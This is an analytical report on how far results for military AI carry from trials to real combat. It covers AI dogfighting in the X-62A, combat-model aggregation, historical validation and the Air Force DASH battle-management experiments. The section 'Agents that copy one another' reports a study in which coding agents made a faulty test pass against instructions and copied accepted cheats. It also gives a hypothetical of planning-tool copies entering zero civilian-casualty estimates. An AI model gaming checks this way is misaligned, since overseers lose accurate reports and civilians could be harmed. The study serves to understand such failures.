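A safety pilot sat in the X-62A on every flight and could switch off the AI independently, but never had to do so during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents could fly safely under the tested conditions. It is little evidence of how well they fought, because an agent could fly safely and still lose every fight.

The AI also still had help finding its opponent. The X-62A had no sensors that could track another aircraft in every direction, so the crewed F-16 sent its own position over a data link, which an enemy would not do. According to The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told reporters that this data was noisier than in a simulator. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, defended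 the arrangement as a way to isolate variables and said that the flights had still revealed many differences from simulation. His reasoning is sound, because if the team had introduced real flight and real sensors together and the agent had done badly, the engineers would not have known which had caused the problem.

Officials withheld the score for national security reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the 5–0 result carried over to the real aircraft. In Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, Hefron argues that asking who won misses much of what the team tested, which may be true for engineers.

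The closest thing to a public answer came from Frank Kendall, who rode in the X-62A in May 2024 as Secretary of the Air Force. He watched three versions of the software in about a dozen situations against a pilot with 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience, and called it "roughly an even fight", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024). Kendall enthusiastically supported the technology, so he had no obvious reason to play down its performance. The apparently large drop from 5–0 to roughly even is hard to interpret because the agents, the pilots and the safety rules had all changed since 2020, and the later result is one passenger's impression rather than a score.

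### Real sensors and more aircraft

Finding the opponent has since become less of a problem. In April 2026, in the HAVE HEAT test programme, an AI agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet trainer. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reports 27 completed intercepts in eight flights and says earlier tests relied more heavily on simulated target information. Ryan does not give the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated. An intercept also only requires the aircraft to reach a suitable position. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, writes that the Air Force will add a radar next.

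The Air Force has also moved AI control from this single research jet to ordinary F-16s under a programme called VENOM. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that the modified aircraft began flying in June and that an AI agent took control in the air about a month later, with a pilot monitoring from the cockpit. The pilot can hand over control or take it back with a switch.

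| Test | Opponent | How the AI located the opponent | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight final, August 2020 | Human pilot in a simulator | Exact data from the simulator | AI won 5–0 |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Simulated data | Flights completed, with "some differences" from simulation |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Position sent by the F-16 itself | No safety takeovers in the dogfights; score withheld |
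| X-62A, April 2026 | Crewed T-38 | Live infrared sensor | 27 intercepts in eight flights |
| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | None reported | None reported | AI controlled the aircraft in flight |

Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI mock dogfights within visual range as routine and combat at longer range as the next step. AFRL's agents had tried longer-range combat in 2022, but only against a simulated adversary. DARPA also wants to fly several AI-controlled F-16s together. Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* reports this as a plan, so there are still no public results from flying several together. When DARPA (2026) announced the July flights, Valpiani said many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform, and how far people could trust it, in the confusion of modern war.

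### "Every lesson" and "every task"

Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Kohler that every lesson from the X-62A "applies to every task you could give to an autonomous system". He was explaining that dogfighting was only a convenient first problem for testing AI in the air.

For lessons about method, he has a good case. The team learned to give a safety pilot an independent off switch, to swap one AI agent for another in minutes, and to revise an agent and fly it again within hours. The VENOM aircraft already use a similar switch. Another example is Guardrails, a program that overrides commands that would take an aircraft past a set limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights on the X-62A in September 2024 in which a human pilot tried to break the limits, and the program passed all 14 test points. Because Guardrails acts on commands whatever their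 source, the technique should also work with an AI pilot, but someone still has to test that combination.

Even these methods depend on conditions that many tasks lack. A safety pilot can see within seconds that an aircraft is about to hit the ground, but an officer using the weapon-matching tool may not learn for three weeks that it has used up too many long-range missiles, and switching it off will not recover them. Revising software within hours also requires a quick and clear result from each trial. Valpiani said dogfighting was attractive partly because pilots understand it very well and know what winning and losing look like.

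Gray's claim does not hold for measured performance. A win rate in dogfights between F-16s does not predict how well an agent will escort bombers, let alone how well another program will plan a landing. A source quoted by The War Zone went further than Gray, saying that a machine that can dogfight can do "pretty much anything else". Hefron answered this well in the same article with the example of a self-driving car that does well on a closed test track and then fails in downtown San Francisco.

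### A squad in a simulated village

Physicists understand flight well enough to simulate an F-16 accurately. Ground combat is much harder to simulate, even for a force of ten people. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype planning tool for small army units, intended to work with the Next Generation Command and Control system. A squad leader draws a route on a digital map, and the tool either simulates the plan or uses reinforcement learning to look for a better one. Corbett, of the US Army Cyber Institute, tested it with a squad of about ten soldiers attacking an enemy squad of the same size in a model of a training village in California.

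The simulated soldiers move only in fixed formations. They can't send someone ahead to scout, take cover inside buildings, or call for artillery or drones. The learning agent receives its own position and the expected position of the enemy. A plan that works under these rules may be a poor one for real soldiers, who would probably take cover in the buildings first. Corbett thinks the tool can still help leaders estimate movement times, the distances at which fighting will start, and casualties. The movement estimates seem the most reliable, since walking speed depends less on the missing features. The casualty estimates seem the least reliable, because cover greatly affects who gets hit.

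So far the tool hasn't found a winning plan, even in its simplified world. Training took less than four hours, within Corbett's six-hour limit, and the agent's reward levelled off, as it should when learning is complete. But the squad never destroyed the enemy. It killed enemy soldiers in only one of the four variations Corbett tried, and that one had an average reward of 2.04, compared with 8.66 for the highest.

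The scoring rules probably explain part of this. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, while each decision that brought the soldiers closer to it earned 0.002. Over a run of 5,000 steps, an agent could collect up to 10 points just by approaching. Training would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the reward. Corbett proposes starting the search from the squad leader's own plan instead of from random movements, but has not yet tested this or tried the tool with real leaders.

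### Which results survive the step to reality

The four classes of parameter apply to this step as follows.

| Class | Parameters in this step |
|---|---|
| Carries over unchanged | The command an agent gives for a particular set of inputs, on the same type of processor |
| Carries over after re-weighting | An agent's overall win rate when more fights start from a defensive position, if testers have already measured its win rate from each starting position in the air |
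| Needs measuring again | The win rate against human pilots; the error in the opponent's estimated position; the time a real squad takes to cover a route |
| Has no counterpart in the test | In AlphaDogfight, how often the AI loses track of its opponent; in AGAMOTTO, casualties among soldiers sheltering in buildings |

The win rate needs measuring again because real sensors, real aerodynamics and the risk of collision directly affect the outcome of a fight, so re-weighting simulated fights cannot account for them. A better test can also change a parameter's class. In AlphaDogfight, testers could not measure how often an AI loses track of its opponent, because the simulator always supplied the opponent's position. They can now measure this with a live sensor on the X-62A.

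## From one platform to a whole force

Every public dogfight between an AI agent and a human pilot has been one against one. Estimates of what fifty AI-controlled aircraft could do against fifty crewed ones therefore depend on aggregation, which means deriving the behaviour of a large force from that of its parts. Military analysts have done this with tanks, guns and aircraft for more than a century, and have found that the same duel result can be consistent with very different battle outcomes.

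### Lanchester's laws

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known method in 1916. Let *A* and *B* be the number of units each side still has in the fight, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemy units. If every unit can see the enemy and aim, each side's losses depend only on how many enemy units are shooting. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay write the equations, in slightly different letters, as:

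dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Here dA/dt is the rate at which *A* changes over time. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

aA² − bB² = constant

The two sides are evenly matched when this quantity is zero. Analysts call this the square law because a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers. A larger force fires more shots, and each of its units also receives a smaller share of the enemy's fire.

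Lanchester's linear law applies when units fire into an area without seeing individual targets, as when artillery shells a wood. Each shell is more likely to hit something if the wood holds more troops, so each side's losses depend on both *A* and *B*, and the constant quantity becomes aA − bB. The law also applies when soldiers must fight one at a time, for example in a narrow pass.

Suppose a trial shows that an AI-controlled vehicle destroys targets at twice the rate of a crewed one, so that a = 2b. If kills happen at random at those rates, the AI-controlled vehicle will win two duels out of three. Under the square law, 100 AI-controlled vehicles match about 141 crewed ones (√(2 × 100²)). Under the linear law, they match 200. The advantage is therefore equivalent to 41 or 100 extra vehicles, depending on the kind of battle, and the trial doesn't show which kind the army will have to fight.

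The 5–0 AlphaDogfight score would be a weak input to either calculation, because it is compatible with a win rate of only 55%. On the same assumptions, that win rate implies a kill rate 1.2 times the opponent's. A hundred aircraft flown by such an agent would match about 111 crewed ones under the square law and 122 under the linear law.

A battle can be lopsided even when each vehicle on either side would win half its duels. If 100 vehicles meet 100 identical ones that arrive in two groups of 50, the square law leaves the concentrated side with √(100² − 50²), or about 87, vehicles after the first fight and about 71 after the second. It loses 29 vehicles and destroys the whole enemy force. Atkinson and colleagues extend the square law to cover factors such as limits on deployment and on the losses a side will tolerate, and find that some of these further reduce the value of each unit's kill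 rate.

### What modern simulations do instead

Defence analysts no longer forecast wars by solving Lanchester's two equations. In the late 1990s, Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver's *Combat Modeling Issues* called the equations "largely irrelevant" to combat modelling at the US Department of Defense. The department's simulations track many variables, such as terrain, defensive preparations and exposed flanks, and update them at every time step. The strategy can also change during a simulation, for instance when a commander sends reinforcements to a sector in trouble.

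This is a good objection to using 141 or 200 as a forecast, but a simulation of a large force still needs some rule for turning individual effectiveness into losses. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that some simulations use a Lanchester equation locally, for one area and one time step, with kill rates that vary with the circumstances. *Cutting some trees to see the forest* (Hillestad and Juncosa, 1995) reports that most models of air and land combat aggregate weapons, space and the progress of the battle in some way. An analyst who enters a duel result into such a model makes a choice like the one between 141 and 200, perhaps without noticing.

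Davis and colleagues also reject the popular argument that Lanchester equations hold only for identical, stationary units under perfect control. Chemistry teachers often explain the ideal gas law by picturing molecules as billiard balls bouncing between walls, but the law can hold even if that picture is wrong. Likewise, a Lanchester equation may describe a large battle well even though its assumptions are false for each tank, but nobody could tell in advance when it would. Davis and colleagues were sure that simple averages fail in one case, when one side can consistently exploit a longer range.

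### Thirty-three tanks against ninety-nine

In *Experiments in Variable-Resolution Combat Modeling*, Hillestad, Owen and Blumenthal (1993) simulated that case for RAND, a US research institute. In their scenario, 33 tanks defended a position against 99. The defenders could destroy targets up to 4 km away, and the attackers only up to 3 km. Every tank fired six shots a minute at the nearest enemy tank that seemed to be still in action. The ground was flat and without cover, and the battle continued until one side had no tanks left. Hits depended partly on chance, so the researchers ran each version of the battle 30 times.

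An old planning rule holds that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, which suggests that 99 tanks attacking 33 defenders would be an even fight. When the attackers advanced at 30 km/h, the defenders won all 30 battles. The whole attacking force took about four minutes to cross the zone in which it could not shoot back. In that time the defenders, each firing six shots a minute, fired 792 shots. One shot in eight destroyed a tank, which was enough to destroy all 99. At 45 km/h the crossing takes a third less time, so the same arithmetic gives 66 kills and leaves 33 attackers facing 33 defenders. The defenders won 24 of the 30 battles at that speed, with heavy losses. At higher speeds the attackers had the advantage.

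Hillestad and colleagues then kept the speed at 45 km/h and changed other conditions.

| Change to the 45 km/h battle | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Defenders won 24 of 30 |
| Attackers put all three battalions in front instead of two | Attackers won most battles |
| Both sides took ten seconds to notice that a tank was dead | Attackers won most battles |
| Only the attackers took ten seconds to notice | Defenders had the advantage |

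None of these changes affected how well one tank shot at another, so a duel on a firing range would have given the same result in every row. Noticing ten seconds late that the enemy is dead does no harm in a duel, but in this battle it led the defenders to waste shots on wrecks while other tanks drove past. A trial of one AI-controlled vehicle against one opponent cannot measure the effect of this delay, or how often several vehicles waste fire on the same target, because neither problem arises in a duel.

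The researchers also ran the battle in a simpler model, a spreadsheet that treated whole companies, battalions or regiments as single blocks. At low speeds the two models' results agreed. At higher speeds the spreadsheet gave the defenders a much larger advantage, mainly because it left out a shell's flight time of about three seconds. In the detailed model, tanks often fired at a target that a shell already in flight was about to destroy. Lowering the spreadsheet's rate of fire from six shots a minute to four made the results agree at 45 km/h, but the researchers had found that figure by trial and error and could not guarantee that it would work at any other speed.

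The size of the blocks could change which side won. With company-sized blocks, the defenders won at 45 km/h. With the attacking regiment as one block, all its tanks came into range at the same moment and the attackers won. An analyst can correct for this by allowing only part of each block to fire. Allowing three-quarters to fire fitted the detailed results better than allowing two-thirds, even though two out of every three attacking units were in front. Hillestad and colleagues concluded that they did not yet know how to scale results from one level to another.

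In a separate set of runs, 99 tanks fought 99 identical ones. Blue won 14 battles and Red won 16, and the winners finished with between 3 and 37 tanks. The results averaged out to a draw, though almost no single battle ended in one. A model that produces only one result doesn't show this spread, which is widest in close fights. Analysts often study close fights because budgets seldom allow for overwhelming force.

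The set-up is very artificial, so it would be a mistake to apply a figure like three-quarters to real forces. Added complications can also have counterintuitive effects. When one of the researchers added terrain that blocked lines of sight, it helped the attackers because they spent less time under fire. The experiment is still strong evidence that good duel results do not determine the outcome of a battle, since a single counterexample is enough to show that.

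### Davis's conditions for valid aggregation

Multi-resolution modelling means building models of the same events at different levels of detail. In *Multi-resolution Modeling and Integrated Families of Models*, Davis and Zeigler set out the levels that defence analysts use.

| Level | Time span | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Fractions of a second to seconds | Performance of a component or weapon |
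| Engagement | Seconds to minutes | Probability of a kill |
| Mission or battle | Minutes to hours | Losses on one side for each loss on the other |
| Theatre or campaign | Days to weeks | Movement and shrinkage of whole forces |

AlphaDogfight tested AI at the engagement level. Davis and Zeigler consider the gap between test-range data and campaign effectiveness too wide to bridge easily. They add that planning figures, such as the number of vehicles an aircraft destroys per flight, often have no documented basis.

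*An Introduction to Variable-Resolution Modeling and Cross-Resolution Model Connection* (Davis, 1993) describes a simple way to check whether a large-scale model agrees with a detailed one. An analyst can run the detailed model and add up the results, or add up the forces first and run the large-scale model. The models are consistent if both methods give the same totals. Davis warns that an approximation may pass this check only in situations close to the ones the analyst used to tune it, or only for a short time.

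Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, considers the case where the square law is exactly true in every sector of a front. Whether a valid law exists for the whole theatre then depends on strategy, command and control, and how long battles last compared with the time it takes to move forces, all of which lie outside the detailed model.

In the simplest case, both armies spread out evenly and stay where they are. The square law then holds for the theatre too, but each side's kill rate shrinks by the share of its force in reserve. An army that keeps 30% of its tanks back fights with 70% of the kill rate expected from a test of those tanks.

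Concentration makes a larger difference. Davis finds that an attacker that needs odds of 3:1 to break even within a sector typically needs only about 1.5:1 across a theatre with several sectors. For example, if 100 defending units are spread evenly over ten sectors, an attacker with 150 units can send 30 against 10 in each of three sectors and use its other 60 to tie down the defenders in the remaining seven. This works less well if the defenders can break off the fight, gather their forces and return before the battle is over. In mobile warfare where the defender has no special advantage, the break-even ratio may fall to 0.8 or 0.9.

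A model can reasonably treat a division as one block with a single strength if the division has time between battles to merge damaged units and share out its remaining tanks. If the division fights again within hours, its losses from the first battle will still be uneven when the second begins, and a model that tracks only total strength can't represent that.

More detail and faster computers would not remove these problems. Davis and Bigelow (1998), in *Experiments in Multiresolution Modeling (MRM)*, call the impression that truth lies in detailed models "simply wrong", because most such models follow a script and leave out strategy and adaptation. Davis and Zeigler compare working out a force's behaviour from its individual units with deriving the behaviour of a gas from its molecules, which is already hard. The military problem is harder because commanders deliberately depart from average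 behaviour, for example by massing their forces where the enemy is weak. Even a perfect simulation of one AI-controlled vehicle would not show where a commander will send a hundred of them.

### Checks against history

Analysts can check a large-scale model by running it on a real campaign. The Dupuy Institute, a US organisation that studies historical combat, has two databases for this, and its *Battles versus Campaigns (for Validation)* (2019) describes their size. The Ardennes database has daily records for 32 days of the Battle of the Bulge in 1944–45, in which 36 American and British divisions fought 32 German divisions and brigades. The Kursk database follows 17 German divisions, 37 Soviet rifle divisions and 10 Soviet tank and mechanised corps. It covers only the German offensive in the south, from 4 to 18 July 1943, according to the institute's *Validation Data Bases Available (Kursk)*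 (2019), but that offensive alone was about as large as the Battle of the Bulge. The institute has divided the Kursk database into 192 engagements.

The US Army's Center for Army Analysis compared its theatre model, the Concepts Evaluation Model, with the Ardennes data, using a version of the model that includes chance (Bauman 1997). The Dupuy Institute calls the overall match fairly good on measures such as the final front line, total tank losses and ammunition use. But the theatre model took its loss rates from a second model, ATCAL, which took its inputs from COSAGE, a simulation of smaller battles. The study did not check ATCAL or COSAGE against individual engagements.

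The total could therefore have been right because errors cancelled out, for instance if the model overestimated losses in half the divisions and underestimated them in the rest. This matters for anyone who wants to work upwards from a test of one AI-controlled tank, because the test result would enter at the bottom level of the chain, which nobody checked.

Lawrence (2019), in *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases*, calls the Ardennes study "one of the few actual validations ever done" outside his own institute's work, and says that nobody had used the Kursk database to validate a combat model. Lawrence heads the Dupuy Institute and managed both databases, so he has an interest in showing that other people validate too little. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), who have no such stake, reach a similar view in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*. They cite 2022 research by Minguela-Castro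 and colleagues, which found that few tactical or operational models other than physics-based ones have ever been adequately validated. Known physical laws can be used to model a missile's flight, but modeling a division's attack also requires predicting what people will do.

Lanchester's laws have done badly in these checks. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) revisited an earlier analysis by Bracken, using data from the entire campaign and adding air sorties, and concluded that neither the square law nor the linear law fits. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, looked for the versions of the equations that best fit daily data from both battles. Lawrence, summarizing the tests on the two databases, says the equations failed. The real value of a duel result could therefore be below 141 or above 200.

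Part of the mismatch may come from the records. Some units at Kursk reported casualties only once every three or five days, so the institute's staff divided the totals among the days using evidence such as how heavily each unit was fighting. That could spoil a day-by-day fit even if the law were true, but it would have little effect on totals for the whole battle.

Some analysts doubt that history can validate a model at all, because a campaign happens only once and a mismatch may mean that the campaign was unusual, not that the model is wrong. The Dupuy Institute replies that the Ardennes alone offers more than 2,000 division-days to compare. This answer is convincing for predictions of a division's daily losses but much less so for predictions about strategy, because all those division-days followed from a few decisions by the same commanders in the same winter.

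### From trials to combat

The kill rates used in these models usually come from trials, in which nobody is trying to kill the crew. In an argument published by the Dupuy Institute, the military historian Trevor Dupuy said that fear is the most distinctive feature of combat and that no laboratory, field test or exercise can reproduce it. He concluded that researchers can study its effect only through the records of past battles.

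The British analyst David Rowland used historical data in this way to study combat degradation, the loss of performance between trials and battle. The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* cites his 1989 paper on combat performance with small arms and his 2006 book *The Stress of Battle*. A degradation factor is the rate at which a weapon causes losses in battle divided by its rate in a comparable trial. Because the factor multiplies the kill rate, an error in it also causes an error in any forecast for the whole force.

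AI complicates this because the two sides may lose effectiveness for different reasons. Suppose an AI-controlled vehicle and a crewed one perform equally well in a trial. If combat stress cuts the crew's kill rate to a quarter and leaves the AI unaffected, 100 AI-controlled vehicles match 200 crewed ones under the square law. If jamming cuts the AI's kill rate to a quarter while the crew's falls by half, 100 AI-controlled vehicles match only 71 crewed ones. These factors are invented, but they show that a tie in a trial could hide a large advantage for either side. Dupuy's remedy is also of limited use for a new AI weapon, which has little or no combat record to study.

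### Agents that copy one another

Each tank in the RAND simulations followed the same rules in every battle, and only its surroundings changed. AI agents can also change their behavior in response to other agents. Richard and colleagues questioned the composability assumption mostly by reasoning from how agents work, but there is now experimental evidence of one way it fails.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write special-case code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete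 the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

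If 16 agents start independently and each has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. Once the check accepts that cheat, nearly all the other agents may cheat too. A tester who knew only the 7% figure would expect about one cheat in the team. The average result for one agent is therefore a poor guide to the team, just as the average of the 99-against-99 tank battles was a poor guide to any one battle.

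Agents also cheated more when told what the system would accept, even with no cheat to copy. In one experiment, Vaid told single agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and had not read that sentence. When the record did contain an accepted cheat, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68% if a line in the record reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and also that the record shows them a method that works. The second explanation would explain why, after an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

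The models differed greatly. In one experiment, when the record contained no cheats, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 17%. After one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 58%. The difference between 9% and 17% could be chance, but GPT-4.1 clearly cheated often after exposure despite its low rate without it. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That result may depend on the setting, because Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

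Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on the second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The spread evidently depends on the task, though two problems are too few to show how.

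All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often military planning agents would break a rule. But cheating can spread this way wherever agents share a record and an automatic check sometimes accepts bad work, and a headquarters could easily have both. Suppose several copies of the weapon-matching tool share a log, and the system accepts any pairing that includes an estimate of civilian casualties. If one copy starts entering zero whenever it has no data, the others can see from the log that its pairings are accepted. Testers who examined each copy alone, with an empty log, could not see the habit spread.

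Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work, and that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of agents still cheated if the record had left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted. A useful team test would therefore have to reproduce both the number of agents and the order in which they receive approvals and warnings.

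## From one domain to several

Each side in the RAND tank battles had only one kind of unit. A multi-domain operation combines satellites, ships, aircraft and cyber teams. These do different jobs, so analysts can't estimate the operation's outcome by scaling up a result for one of them. The US Air Force's DASH experiments are the main public test of AI planning tools on such operations.

### The DASH rounds

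DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes the model behind the series. The model divides command and control into 52 decisions. Thirteen of them belong to battle management, the direction of forces during a fight, and each feeds into the next. Each round in 2025 tested one of the 13. A larger follow-up called MASH (the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) combined three of them.

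| Round | Task | Participants | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield | US and Canadian crews; tools from four companies and one military team | Decisions seven times as fast with the tools; three times as many valid solutions; about as many errors as people made |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best available weapon for a target | US crews; tools from six companies and one military team | Over 6,000 solutions from each of two companies to about 20 problems in an hour; about as many errors as people made |
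| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan everything that must happen around the chosen weapon | US, Canadian and British crews; tools from six companies and one military team | 97% of the best tool's plans valid, against 48% of people's, which took about 19 minutes |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | US Air Force and Space Force crews; tools from six companies and one military team | Five or six tasks in the time one crew had needed for one; no figure for validity |

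According to the Air Force's calls for proposals for DASH 2 and DASH 3, reposted by BidNet Direct, the organisers planned to count the decision opportunities that crews noticed or missed, time the decisions, check them for errors and ask operators how confident they were. The published results of both rounds cover speed and errors but not missed opportunities, so a tool could score 97% on the problems it recognised while overlooking others. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, an officer at DASH 2 said the tools sometimes failed to recognise a message, which makes this a real possibility.

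Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that DASH 1 crews first worked through a scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice. Practice alone probably does not explain a sevenfold gain, but the organisers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools by having half the crews start with the tools.

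The speed figures for DASH 2 vary widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the machines were 16 times faster. Another officer said the machines took eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, a 120-fold difference. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference from the same times, because the machines produced ten plans and the people produced three.

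DASH 2 also covered more domains than its task suggests. DefenseScoop reports that crews could choose from Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities as well as aircraft. Comparing DASH 2 with DASH 3 therefore can't show the effect of adding domains, because both rounds included several and the task changed from choosing a weapon to building a plan. A cleaner test would have the same crews use the same tools on one kind of problem, first with only aircraft available and then with the other options added.

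### What the 97% supports

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* adds details about DASH 3 but, like Henley, doesn't give the number of problems or the judges' criteria. It also doesn't identify the judges or say whether they knew which plans came from software. A score that rounds to 97% requires at least 29 plans (28 out of 29), and one that rounds to 48% requires at least 21 (10 out of 21). But one problem can produce many plans, so the number of problems may have been much smaller.

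Reporting only the best tool raises the figure. If all seven tools produced valid plans 85% of the time, and the judges scored 30 independent plans from each, the best of the seven would score about 93% on average and would reach 97% by luck almost three times in ten. The fair comparison would be with the best human crew, but the Air Force did not publish that crew's score or the other tools' scores.

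Apart from any luck, the winner's 97% score reflects both the software and the work the company behind it did to prepare the inputs. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the company had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for the software. In a campaign, new data would arrive every day from several services, and someone would have to keep preparing it.

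The human crews probably scored lower than they normally would. Ohlund said the organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training by giving them multi-domain problems to solve under stress within an hour. Most had trained for air operations, and one had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they normally use. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, but the people often forgot or misremembered what was in them.

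Air crews in a real war could easily face unfamiliar problems under pressure, so 48% may be a reasonable estimate of how they would do without help. It is a poor estimate for a joint headquarters, which has its own specialists in space, cyber and electronic warfare. Even if the best tool's true rate were 85%, its lead over the air crews would be large. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that such a tool would help air crews, but it does not show that the tool would outperform the specialists.

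The tools also did only one of the 13 battle-management steps. If software performed all 13 and got each right 97% of the time, with independent errors, all 13 would be right about 67% of the time (0.97¹³). People checking the steps would raise that figure. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### Subtle errors

Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software in DASH 2 was as accurate as people. Days later, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, told reporters that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when its sensor may not detect the target. Both accounts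 can be true, because people may have made just as many mistakes.

Equal error rates can still carry different risks. A crew that spent 30 seconds on each solution would need 50 hours to check 6,000. But the tools ranked their solutions, so a crew would look only at the first few. The error rate among those few would be the most useful figure, but the Air Force hasn't published it.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued for starting with narrow uses of AI. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he said that in such uses operators have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like and can check them. Adding domains makes this checking harder. A battle manager at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He welcomed suggestions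 he would not have thought of himself, but he is also least able to check those.

DASH 3 did not show that developers had fixed the weather problem. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, a squadron commander said it was important to include weather. But Henley reports that the simulation could not fully represent it, so staff manually announced effects such as closed airfields and delays. A closed airfield tests whether a tool can find another route, but not whether it accounts for cloud blocking an infrared sensor's view.

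### What several domains add

The satellite, cyber team and ship in the running example operate on different timescales. A satellite in low orbit may see the launcher for only a few minutes on each pass. The cyber team may have spent months getting into the network of the radar that protects the launcher, and may be able to use that access only once. The ship's missile then needs time to arrive. A plan that is sound when the software produces it can be useless 15 minutes later because the launcher has moved and the next satellite pass is an hour away.

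The data also differ. Companies at DASH 2 struggled to combine sources from several systems, and reports from different services may contradict one another. Li and colleagues found that models' WARBENCH scores fell sharply when facts were missing or in conflict. The models did not consistently ask for clarification or become more cautious, and they fell back on the simplest numbers available. A human planner who saw that the Navy and the Air Force placed the launcher in different valleys would probably contact someone to resolve the conflict.

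Authority is divided too. Ohlund pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare options for a general who has it. Approval may take hours, so cutting planning time from 19 minutes to one may make little difference to when the missile is fired. Rules of engagement, which state when forces may attack, can also differ within one plan. The ship may already have permission to fire at the launcher, while an attack on a radar network that also guides civilian aircraft may need approval from the capital.

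Finally, an action in one domain can change the situation in another. Switching off the radar protects the missile but removes the signal another ship was using to locate the enemy battery. Jamming the enemy's communications may cut the missile's own data link. Each action would pass a test on its own, so composability fails here too.

Air Force officials tend to emphasise what the domains share. In Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, they said they could extend the model from air, space and the electromagnetic spectrum to land and sea. After MASH, one officer called the tools "directly translatable" to the Navy, Marine Corps and Army (Henley, *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*). A Space Force officer in the latest DASH round said the services' "decision-making challenges are identical",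 and ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that data on operators' workload supported this claim.

Workload data can show that air and space crews feel overloaded for similar reasons, but not that a tool is equally accurate for both, because equally busy crews may still need different software. MASH provides better evidence on the narrower question of whether tools can share data, since different companies' tools did so through software built by the Air Force Research Laboratory. That removes a serious practical obstacle to multi-domain planning.

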